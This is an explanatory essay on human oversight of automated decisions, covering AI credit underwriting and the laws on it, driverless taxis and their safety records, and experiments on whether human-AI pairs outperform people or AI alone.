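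State Bank of India, the country's largest bank, says its digital loan for small firms needs no human intervention once the applicant has submitted the required information. For loans of up to 5 million rupees, it relies on account transactions and sales-tax returns instead of financial statements, Business Standard (2025) reported. In the year to March 2026, the bank used AI to underwrite almost 1 trillion rupees of loans to small firms, according to Outlook Business' *SBI uses AI to underwrite nearly 1 lakh cr in MSME loans*. A managing director said this had freed time that relationship managers used to spend collecting data and doing preliminary analysis. Because that statement describes AI helping with decisions, it is unclear how much of the money was lent without a person's approval.

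### Where officers remain

Loan size is the most obvious reason to keep a person involved, because an officer's afternoon costs a bank about the same whether the loan is for $10,000 or $10 million, but a mistake on the larger one can cost a thousand times more. A later section covers when a human check is worth its cost. Large loans are also harder to score, because a bank may have thousands of past card customers who resemble a new card applicant but only a handful of past loans to shipyards.

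Thin credit records are another reason to use a loan officer. A recent immigrant may have repaid every debt for twenty years in a country whose records the lender can't obtain, and a scorecard rates that person much like someone with no history. An officer can read foreign bank statements or ask about rent. A lender can also buy other data, as MYbank and State Bank of India have done with payments and tax returns, so this reason weakens as more of people's activity leaves electronic records.

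Soft information matters most when the lender and borrower will have to deal with each other again. A bank that lends to a family firm for ten years may need to decide in a bad year whether to wait for repayment, and it can't tell from the firm's repayment record alone whether the owner's recovery plan makes sense. A later section covers field experiments on whether officers who overrule a score usually improve on it.

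In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated a 98 percent chance that the job of loan officer could be automated, possibly within a decade or two. A decade later the United States still had roughly 300,000 loan officers. As with radiologists, though, the number of jobs doesn't show who makes the decisions.

### American law favoured the formula

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned American lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, religion, national origin and age in 1976. Such a ban is awkward for a lender that relies on an officer's impression, because the lender can't easily show what the impression was based on. A scorecard gives every applicant the same points for the same answers, and the lender can show the calculation.

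The regulation under the act went further and gave lenders that use statistical scoring more freedom to consider an applicant's age. To qualify, a scoring system must be "empirically derived" and "demonstrably and statistically sound". The lender must build it from data on real applicants and keep checking that it still predicts repayment. The regulation classes any other system as judgemental. A qualifying system may use age directly, provided that it does not count old age against anyone aged 62 or over. A lender that relies on judgement may consider age only for narrower purposes, such as working out whether the applicant's income will last as long as the loan.

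Lenders must also give refused applicants specific reasons on request, and "your score was too low" is not specific enough. A simple scorecard makes this easy. If the bank refused the roof owner, it could tell her that the missed payment had lowered her score by 30 points and her card balances by 25.

The fairness of credit scoring remained in dispute. In 1982 the marketing scholar Noel Capon criticised it as "brute force empiricism", because it rewarded any trait that correlated with repayment, even if nobody could explain the connection. A formula can also disadvantage a group without using a forbidden trait, for instance by using postcodes. These are objections to scoring people this way, but they do not show that a loan officer would predict repayment better or treat people more fairly.

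### European law offers the applicant a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people in the European Union the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate the decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. A lender that relies on a contract or consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

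The word "solely" gives banks a reason to make human review nominal. A bank could have an employee click "refuse" after every low score and say that a human had decided. European data protection authorities anticipated this. Under their guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice closed a related gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, had given a woman a score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refuse almost all consumer loan applicants with poor scores. The ruling therefore depends on how the score affects the applicant,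 not on who formally signs the refusal.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states later dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They then still had to negotiate the changes to the GDPR with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the original Article 22 remains in force.

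A directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023), added a broader right. The GDPR right depends on a decision being solely automated, but Article 18 of the directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data (Council of the EU, 2023), so a bank can't avoid it by adding a loan officer. The consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own point of view, and request a review of the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer about the automated processing and the right to human assessment.

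Under the same article, a lender that assessed a borrower wrongly can't later cancel the loan or worsen its terms for that reason, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information.

It is less clear how much the review will help. Article 18 sets no deadline for it and does not require a reviewer from outside the team that refused the loan. Guillem Izquierdo writes in *Los derechos del consumidor* that these safeguards may do little for consumers. A reviewer who checks the data will catch a wrong income figure or a debt that belongs to someone else, but one who only looks at the score again will usually reach the same answer.

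The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output and stop it, and they must stay aware of automation bias. The act does not require a person to approve each loan, so a person on the loop, who supervises the system, can be enough. It sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from cameras, where two people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it.

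That duty was due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for many stand-alone uses, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among them. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a private lender's system already in use by then falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Lenders regularly refit their models to new data, so the number of systems covered will depend largely on whether regulators count a refit as a significant change.

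The consumer credit right has applied for only about two weeks, so it is too early to know how many applicants will ask for a review or how many decisions will change. Article 18 does not require lenders to publish either number. Both are needed to measure the effect of reviews, because even a high success rate changes few decisions overall if few applicants ask. If a lender refuses 10,000 people, 100 ask for a review and 30 of them then get the loan, reviewers have changed 30 percent of the cases they saw and 0.3 percent of all refusals. To find out whether the reviewers were right, the lender would also have to track how many of the 30 borrowers repaid.

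## Driving: the claim that a computer could not replace the driver

In the early 2000s, several economists gave driving as an example of work that computers could not take over. A driver has to cope with whatever is on the road, while software that predicts whether a borrower will repay works from a few facts on a form. Levy and Murnane (2004) wrote in *The New Division of Labor* that computers already did almost all of the mortgage underwriter's job. But they argued that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that "it is hard to imagine discovering the ..." behind a driver's behaviour. Nine years later, Frey and Osborne (2013) quoted that sentence in *The Future of Employment* as a judgement that no longer held.

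### Why the left turn looked out of reach

The reasoning comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which called a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Steering through city traffic was not routine by this definition, because people who do it well can't say how they do it. The economists borrowed a phrase for this from the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." For example, a driver waiting to turn left judges the speed of an oncoming van and guesses whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step out, but can say little about the method that a programmer could use.

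Levy and Murnane (2005) argued in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* that a computer can take over a task only if the information comes in a form it can use and rules can describe how to process it. They thought a truck driver's left turn would probably fail both conditions, since the driver relies on sights, sounds and the feel of the brake pedal.

The economists Levy and Murnane took machine learning into account, though people often say they forgot it. They counted as rules the equations that a regression or a neural network estimates from past cases. Their example was Fannie Mae's mortgage software, which predicted default from fourteen items on an application. They ranked tasks by how hard they were to program. Issuing a boarding pass was easy, predicting a default was harder, and the left turn was in the hardest group, along with writing a legal brief.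 They underestimated what estimated rules could do when they wrote that nobody could express the left turn in them, "at least today".

### How the cars got round the missing rules

Suppose an engineer writes a rule by hand that tells a self-driving car to turn if the nearest oncoming car is at least six seconds away. The rule fails if a bus hides a second car, so the engineer has to add an exception, then another for cyclists, and so on without end.

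A learning system is trained on recordings of real traffic, which show what the sensors detected and what each road user did next. A neural network predicts, for example, where an oncoming van will be in five seconds, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the difference between the prediction and the recording. After many repetitions, the network also predicts well in situations that were not in the recordings. Other software then compares possible moves and picks one that stays clear of the predicted paths. Programmers don't have to describe what a hesitating pedestrian looks like. Fannie Mae's fourteen items rest on the same principle, which is applied here to millions of numbers and became practical for driving as data and computing power grew. Many driverless cars also carry laser scanners that measure distance directly, which helps with the first of Levy and Murnane's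 conditions.

Machine learning was only part of what made driverless cars possible, and Autor and colleagues had mentioned the other parts in their footnotes. In one, they cite the economist Herbert Simon's observation that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. Driverless taxi companies control the environment by mapping streets in advance and keeping their cars on them. In another footnote, they warn against assuming that a machine must reproduce everything a worker does. Cash machines replaced much of a bank teller's work even though they couldn't check a signature. Similarly, a driverless taxi can refer the cases it can't resolve to a person.

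Whether the economists were wrong depends on how their claims are read. Autor and colleagues wrote that programmers could not "at present" state the rules, which was true in 2003 and was not a prediction. Levy and Murnane also said that the boundary between people and computers moves. If their remark about the left turn meant that computers would not become able to drive in traffic, it was wrong. Frey and Osborne date the failure to October 2010, when Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves, but those cars had a person behind the wheel. A better date is October 2020, when Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a taxi service with nobody at the wheel to the public in suburban Phoenix.

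### Shladover's date of 2075

Steven Shladover had worked on automated vehicles for decades and helped found a research programme on them at the University of California, Berkeley. In the 2016 Scientific American article *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like*, he predicted that vehicles capable of driving in every situation "will not be here until 2075". He added that they could arrive sooner, but not by much.

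That date applies to level five on a scale from SAE International, an engineering society. A level-five car can drive anywhere a person can. A level-four car also needs no human backup, but works only under set conditions, such as on certain streets or in good weather. Shladover expected level four within about ten years. A driverless city taxi is level four, so it doesn't refute the prediction about 2075. That prediction has held so far, since no company offers a car that can drive itself on any road in any weather.

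Shladover correctly predicted when level four would arrive, but he was mostly wrong about where. He expected it in parking garages closed to pedestrians, in slow campus shuttles, in separate lanes for buses and trucks, and above all in private cars on mapped stretches of freeway. He joked that on city streets where pedestrians might run out, people should probably walk or take the subway. Instead, level four arrived first in taxis on ordinary city streets. According to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026), Waymo did not open freeway rides to the public until November 2025 and stopped them for more than two months in 2026.

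His reasons were also only partly right. He worried that if cars learned from experience, two identical ones would behave differently after a year on different roads. Companies avoided this by training the software centrally and sending every car the same version, but this means every car shares the same faults. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses.

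He also wrote that testers would need hundreds of millions of miles, if not billions, to demonstrate safety, and called that impractical. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). It drove many of those miles with paying passengers. A taxi company can start with a few cars in a quiet suburb and build up evidence as it operates, which an airline could not do for single-pilot flying.

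### The driverless cars promised for 2020

Optimists set earlier dates for self-driving cars and missed them. In 2016 Ford promised a car with no steering wheel for ride-hailing services in 2021. The next year it invested in Argo AI, a start-up that closed in 2022. John Zimmer, a founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote in 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year. Tesla began carrying passengers in June 2025 with 10 to 12 robotaxis and a safety monitor in each. It had just over 1,300 robotaxis by December 2026, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

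All three forecasts failed. Carlos Ghosn, then head of Nissan, predicted that automated cars would be on the road by 2020. His claim is harder to score, because if "automated" covers a car that keeps its lane while the driver watches, Nissan was selling one by then. Shladover complained about this vagueness in 2016. He wrote that marketers worded their publicity to allow many interpretations and that journalists had reason to choose the most exciting. Frey and Osborne, who were not selling cars, wrote in 2013 that truck driving would "soon be automated". They gave no date, but thirteen years later a person still drives nearly every truck.

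Waymo's Phoenix service met the 2020 deadline with less than three months to spare. Someone who had predicted only that some members of the public would be riding in driverless cars by then would have been right.

### Where nobody sits at the wheel

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operated in 15 American cities by late October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). That month it opened to anyone with its app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). The best public figures come from California, where companies must report to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard found in the commission's data that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, up 50 percent from a year earlier.

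Tesla ran its first taxis with a person aboard who could step in. In August, Bonk reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without one (2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Tesla's total of unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by early September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In the week to 18 October, its cars drove 438,000 such miles in Austin. Musk declared victory because Waymo's weekly average there was 406,000, but Lambert points out that this average was for April to June. Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in that quarter, while Tesla's best week had 558,000. On 2 December, Tesla claimed a total of 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes that the company did not say whether this included supervised miles. Some of Tesla's cars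 in Austin and Dallas have no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside could take over.

Services in China are of similar size. Baidu, the largest operator there, reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025.

The claim that a computer could not replace the driver has failed for taxi rides in these cities, but it still holds for nearly all other driving. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. Waymo's 3.9 million miles a week come to about 200 million a year, or one mile in every 16,000.

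Removing the driver has not made the business profitable either. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that contains Waymo and several smaller ventures lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo has been funding its expansion with $16 billion from investors and, since October, a $5 billion loan.

### The crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Up to June 2026, it reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, a reduction of 95 percent. That works out to about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Waymo also reports 841 fewer crashes with any injury, a reduction of 82 percent.

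This is the company's own analysis, and its results depend on the choice of benchmark. Injury figures make Waymo's fleet look safer than it is because its cars often drive empty, with nobody inside to hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one occupant. In California, 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. Crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle are a fairer measure, because an airbag can open in an empty car, and these were also down by 82 percent.

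Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers. The institute compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same four places, and found 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate in Austin, but that result is probably based on few miles, because Waymo did not open to the public there until 2025.

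Insurance claims provide a check on safety that doesn't rely on police or company reports. A study cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) found that, over 25.3 million miles, property damage claims for autonomous vehicles were 88 percent lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92 percent lower. Compared with new human-driven cars with modern safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent.

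*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reviews a study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles that sorted crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, the kind of place where Levy and Murnane thought a computer could not handle a left turn. The paper also notes that studies of crash rates need an operator's mileage, so they cover only companies that publish it. Waymo's record is therefore no evidence that another company's cars are safe.

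Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to show how they compare with human drivers on deaths. Shladover cited one fatal crash for every 3.3 million hours of human driving. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had two or three fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has covered. Chance could easily double or halve a number that small. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the figures can't be extended to snowy country roads.

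### What people still do

Companies that run driverless taxis employ many people to clean and charge the cars, fetch the ones that break down and talk to passengers. In Atlanta, Waymo has paid couriers from the delivery company DoorDash to close doors that passengers left open, because a car can't leave until its doors are shut.

Remote assistance is the work closest to driving. When a Waymo car can't resolve a situation, such as a half-blocked street, it sends a question and camera images to a staff member, who answers or suggests a path. Waymo says that these workers do not steer and that the car can reject their advice. In February 2026 the company told the US Senate that about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Pony.ai, a Chinese operator, reported one for every 20 cars in 2025.

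In the California data, Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 per 100 rides and one every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, said in 2023 that its cars received remote help every four to five miles. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since the California figure covers only stops, and a car can also get advice while it is moving.

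So few people can serve so many cars because few cars usually need help at once. The California stops average 73 an hour. If each took two minutes to resolve, between two and three people would be busy at any moment. Staff can't keep up when many cars need help at once, as happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some sent staff a request for confirmation first, and the requests arrived faster than people could answer them. Cars stood still in the road, and Waymo suspended its service.

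Remote assistance is exception handling on the ladder of control, so staff can't catch a mistake that the car doesn't flag, such as passing a school bus it has misread. Their answers can also introduce mistakes. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, a Waymo car in Austin sent a remote worker a question in January 2026 about whether a school bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

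Managers have a different kind of control, which belongs on the bottom rung. They decide which streets the cars may use and can withdraw the whole fleet from a type of road, as Waymo did with freeways in 2026.

### The safety driver in Tempe

Before companies remove the driver, they test their cars with a person "on the loop", who sits at the wheel, watches and takes over if necessary. The weakness of this arrangement became clear on the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car.

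The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier movements and predicted her path from scratch. Uber's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an imminent collision, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before acting, to avoid braking violently for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory emergency braking while its own system was driving. The design relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to prevent any crash that the software didn't.

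Vasquez was looking at a phone that was playing a television show. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

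In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Vasquez had neglected her only task, but the company that chose the one-second delay and the one-person crew faced no prosecution. This outcome fits the researcher Madeleine Elish's theory of blame, which is covered later.

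### From a driver to a company that answers

Traffic law long assumed that every car has a driver. Article 8 of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that most European countries have joined, requires every car to have a driver who can control it at all times. Two amendments have loosened this rule. The first, which took effect in 2016, allowed automated systems that meet UN technical rules or that the driver can override or switch off. The second, in force since July 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as met while a car uses an automated driving system that complies with national law. The United States never joined the treaty, so its states could allow driverless cars earlier.

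If a car has no driver, someone else has to answer for speeding or for a death, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns this responsibility to companies. A firm that wants its car approved as self-driving must become an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for how the car drives and can be fined or lose its authorisation. A person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must still take over when the car issues a valid request. Journeys with no such person need a licensed operator. The act requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

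If such a law had applied in Tempe, it might not have helped Vasquez, because Uber was testing a prototype and her job was to watch it. Such a law grants immunity only after a regulator has accepted that nobody needs to watch the car.

Germany's 2021 act allows cars without drivers in approved areas, but still requires a human "technical supervisor" who can shut a car down remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch each car all the time.

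American rules have changed piecemeal. In 2016 the federal road safety agency told Google that it would treat the company's driving software as the "driver" under certain vehicle standards. In 2022 it removed the assumption that a car has a steering wheel from its crash-protection rules. Rules on traffic tickets took longer to change. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because no human had been driving. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance instead, which also goes to the state's motor vehicle department.

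When one company is answerable for a car's crashes, there is one less reason to keep a person in the car. Waymo runs its own fleet, so it already bears much of the cost of its crashes and can decide for itself whether a driver would be worth the wages. By contrast, a hospital whose insurer excludes unsupervised software needs a doctor to sign the report. Public fear of driverless cars, covered in a later section, has slowed the removal of drivers less than might be expected, since a taxi service needs only a minority of people to be willing to ride.

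### Trucks and the people who must sit in them

In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill, backed by the Teamsters union, that would have required a trained human safety operator in every self-driving vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The union argued that a truck of up to 80,000 pounds can do enormous damage if it fails, and that thousands of drivers would lose their jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it was unnecessary because state agencies already had the power to regulate such trucks. The legislature passed a similar bill in 2024, and Newsom vetoed that too.

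Driverless trucks stayed off California's roads after the vetoes because the motor vehicle department's own rules still banned them. In April 2025 the department proposed lifting the ban. The first driverless truck services started in Texas, which had no such rule. In December 2024 Kodiak, a self-driving truck company, began delivering sand without drivers on private roads in the Texas oilfields. In spring 2025 Aurora, a rival, sent its first trucks with nobody aboard along the public highway between Dallas and Houston.

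Within weeks Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which built the trucks and was concerned about some prototype parts in them. No regulator had asked for this. Aurora said that the observer was not needed for safety and would not drive, and that the software would handle even an emergency stop.

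## Experiments on whether a human check improves the result

Aurora said the observer in its trucks was not needed for safety, but many people assume that adding a person to a machine can only help, because the person can accept the machine's right answers and correct its wrong ones. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving the same task to people, to machines, and to people working with machines.

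### The pair against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each measured how well the person, the AI and the pair performed. They compared the pair with the person alone, and then with whichever of the two did better alone. The second comparison matters more for deciding whether to keep a human check, because an organisation whose software already beats its staff could let the software decide.

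The differences are given as Hedges' *g*. This is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary), with a correction for small samples. On average, the pair beat the person alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.23, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39.

The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. In one experiment that used the same design for several tasks, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent and the pair with 69 percent, so the pair did worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. The same pattern appeared across all the experiments, with pairs gaining 0.46 over the better party when that was the person and losing 0.54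 when it was the AI.

More than 95 percent of these systems had a human in the loop who made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. If so, a human check tends to stop helping at about the point where the AI becomes better at the task than the person checking it.

The comparison is slightly unfair to pairs because, if the person and the AI are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in any given experiment, and the pair then has to beat the luckier score. But the same bias applies when the person scores higher, and pairs still gained in those experiments, so it can't explain the pattern.

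The type of task mattered too. Pairs lost 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, such as diagnosis. They gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. Most predictions about humans in the loop concern the first type of task.

Most of those experiments predate today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They covered 420 papers and found similar results. Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers had measured the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and Vaccaro and her colleagues checked only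 30 at each stage.

Two well-known experiments, both using models that are now old, show what a person can and can't add to a language model's work. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave written cases to 50 physicians and let half use GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that code reviewers using a bug-finding model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

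### How radiologists used a program better than most of them

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, examined why pairs of humans and AI perform worse than hoped. They hired 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each X-ray, a radiologist saw either the image alone, the image with the AI's estimated probability of disease, the image with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

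The program was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Showing them its estimates moved their answers closer to the program's but did not make them more accurate on average, and it slowed them by about 4 percent. Showing them the clinical history, which the program never saw, reduced their average error by 4 percent. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the program lacked, and a statistical formula that combined their unaided answers with the program's estimates was more accurate than either alone.

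The radiologists gave the program's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and they mistakenly treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves. If a radiologist notices a hazy patch on a lung and the program's estimate reflects the same patch, the estimate adds little, but the radiologist counts the patch twice. When the program put the chance of disease between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists raised their own estimates, though correct reasoning would on average have lowered them. The program improved their answers when it gave disease a very low probability and worsened them when its estimate was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

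The program dates from 2019, and the "correct" answers were human opinions, so the experiment can't show how a radiologist would do with the best current software. But the second mistake, double counting, is a risk with any program that reads the same image as the radiologist, however good the program is.

### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

The mammography experiments seem to show the opposite problem, which is too much trust. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, the researchers made 12 wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly:

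| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced automation bias without removing it. Experts did better in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined brain scans. The AI had wrongly marked some of the scans as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable both times, but that figure comes from just 30 readings.

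A false "all clear" is more dangerous than a false alarm, because nobody may look again. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent to 39 percent when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed they also looked at those images less closely.

The absence of a message can also mislead people. *The message matters* reports laboratory experiments in which participants searched mammograms for rare cancers. They missed more cancers when the computer gave no message or advised against recalling the woman. The effect was stronger when every image came with a message than when only some did. This is a problem for any check that relies on the software to point the person to its own mistakes.

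The findings of too little trust in one experiment and too much in the others can both be true. A reader who follows advice only half the time loses much of the benefit of good advice and still makes extra mistakes when the advice is bad. The mammography studies measured the harm from bad advice, while Agarwal and colleagues measured the net effect of good and bad advice.

### Loan officers against the software

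The evidence from lending is stronger because two experiments took place in working businesses, with real money. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied one of America's ten largest car lenders, which introduced automated underwriting in 2013. The firm randomly assigned about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships to either the software or its human underwriters, and about 140,000 of them became loans.

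The software earned 10.2 percent more profit per loan than the humans did. Its default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 6.8 percent, which implies that nearly a quarter of the humans' borrowers defaulted. The software also charged about 0.44 percentage points more interest, so some of the extra profit came from borrowers paying more. Profit per loan doesn't show which method earned more in total, because a lender that charges more may win fewer customers.

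Some of the human underwriters' losses came from their incentives. The lender imposed stricter terms on high-risk borrowers whose loan exceeded 125 percent of the car's value. Human underwriters tended to approve risky borrowers just below that threshold, where they could still offer dealers a competitive rate. Among loans just below it, those underwritten by the software had a default rate 8 percentage points lower after three years than those underwritten by humans. Underwriters with different incentives might have done better, but a bank that relies on their judgement also has to set those incentives.

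The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but that people's results fell sharply on complex ones. This finding contradicts the usual defence of loan officers, which is that judgement matters most in difficult cases.

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested letting people adjust the software's recommendation instead of replacing the software. They studied 428 lenders, which were firms that let business customers pay later and used a credit-scoring service to decide how much each customer could owe. The researchers gave a random half of the lenders a slider to raise or lower the recommended credit limit. Late payments fell 13 percent more among these lenders than among the others.

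The whole gain came from customers that were private firms with no public accounts or social media presence. For other customers, the slider made no measurable difference to late payments, except that lenders did worse with customers they were competing for. The lenders won more sales from those customers, so they may have accepted the risk deliberately. The experiment followed payments for only two months after the change. Costello also sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

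The two experiments gave conflicting results on hard cases, probably because the people in them had different information. A supplier may have dealt with a small customer for years and heard about its troubles directly. An underwriter at a national car lender works from the same dealership file as the software. A complicated file alone is therefore a poor reason to involve officers. Letting them overrule a score seems to help when they have information that the software lacks, which fits the older theory of soft information.

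### Taking over after a period of watching

Drivers and pilots who supervise a machine may have only seconds to act. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers needed 2.7 seconds on average to take over from the car. Study averages ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, and drivers holding a phone or tablet were much slower. In Tempe, Uber's software detected the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

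Drivers who take over from an automated car may also not drive well at first. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the car handed back control.

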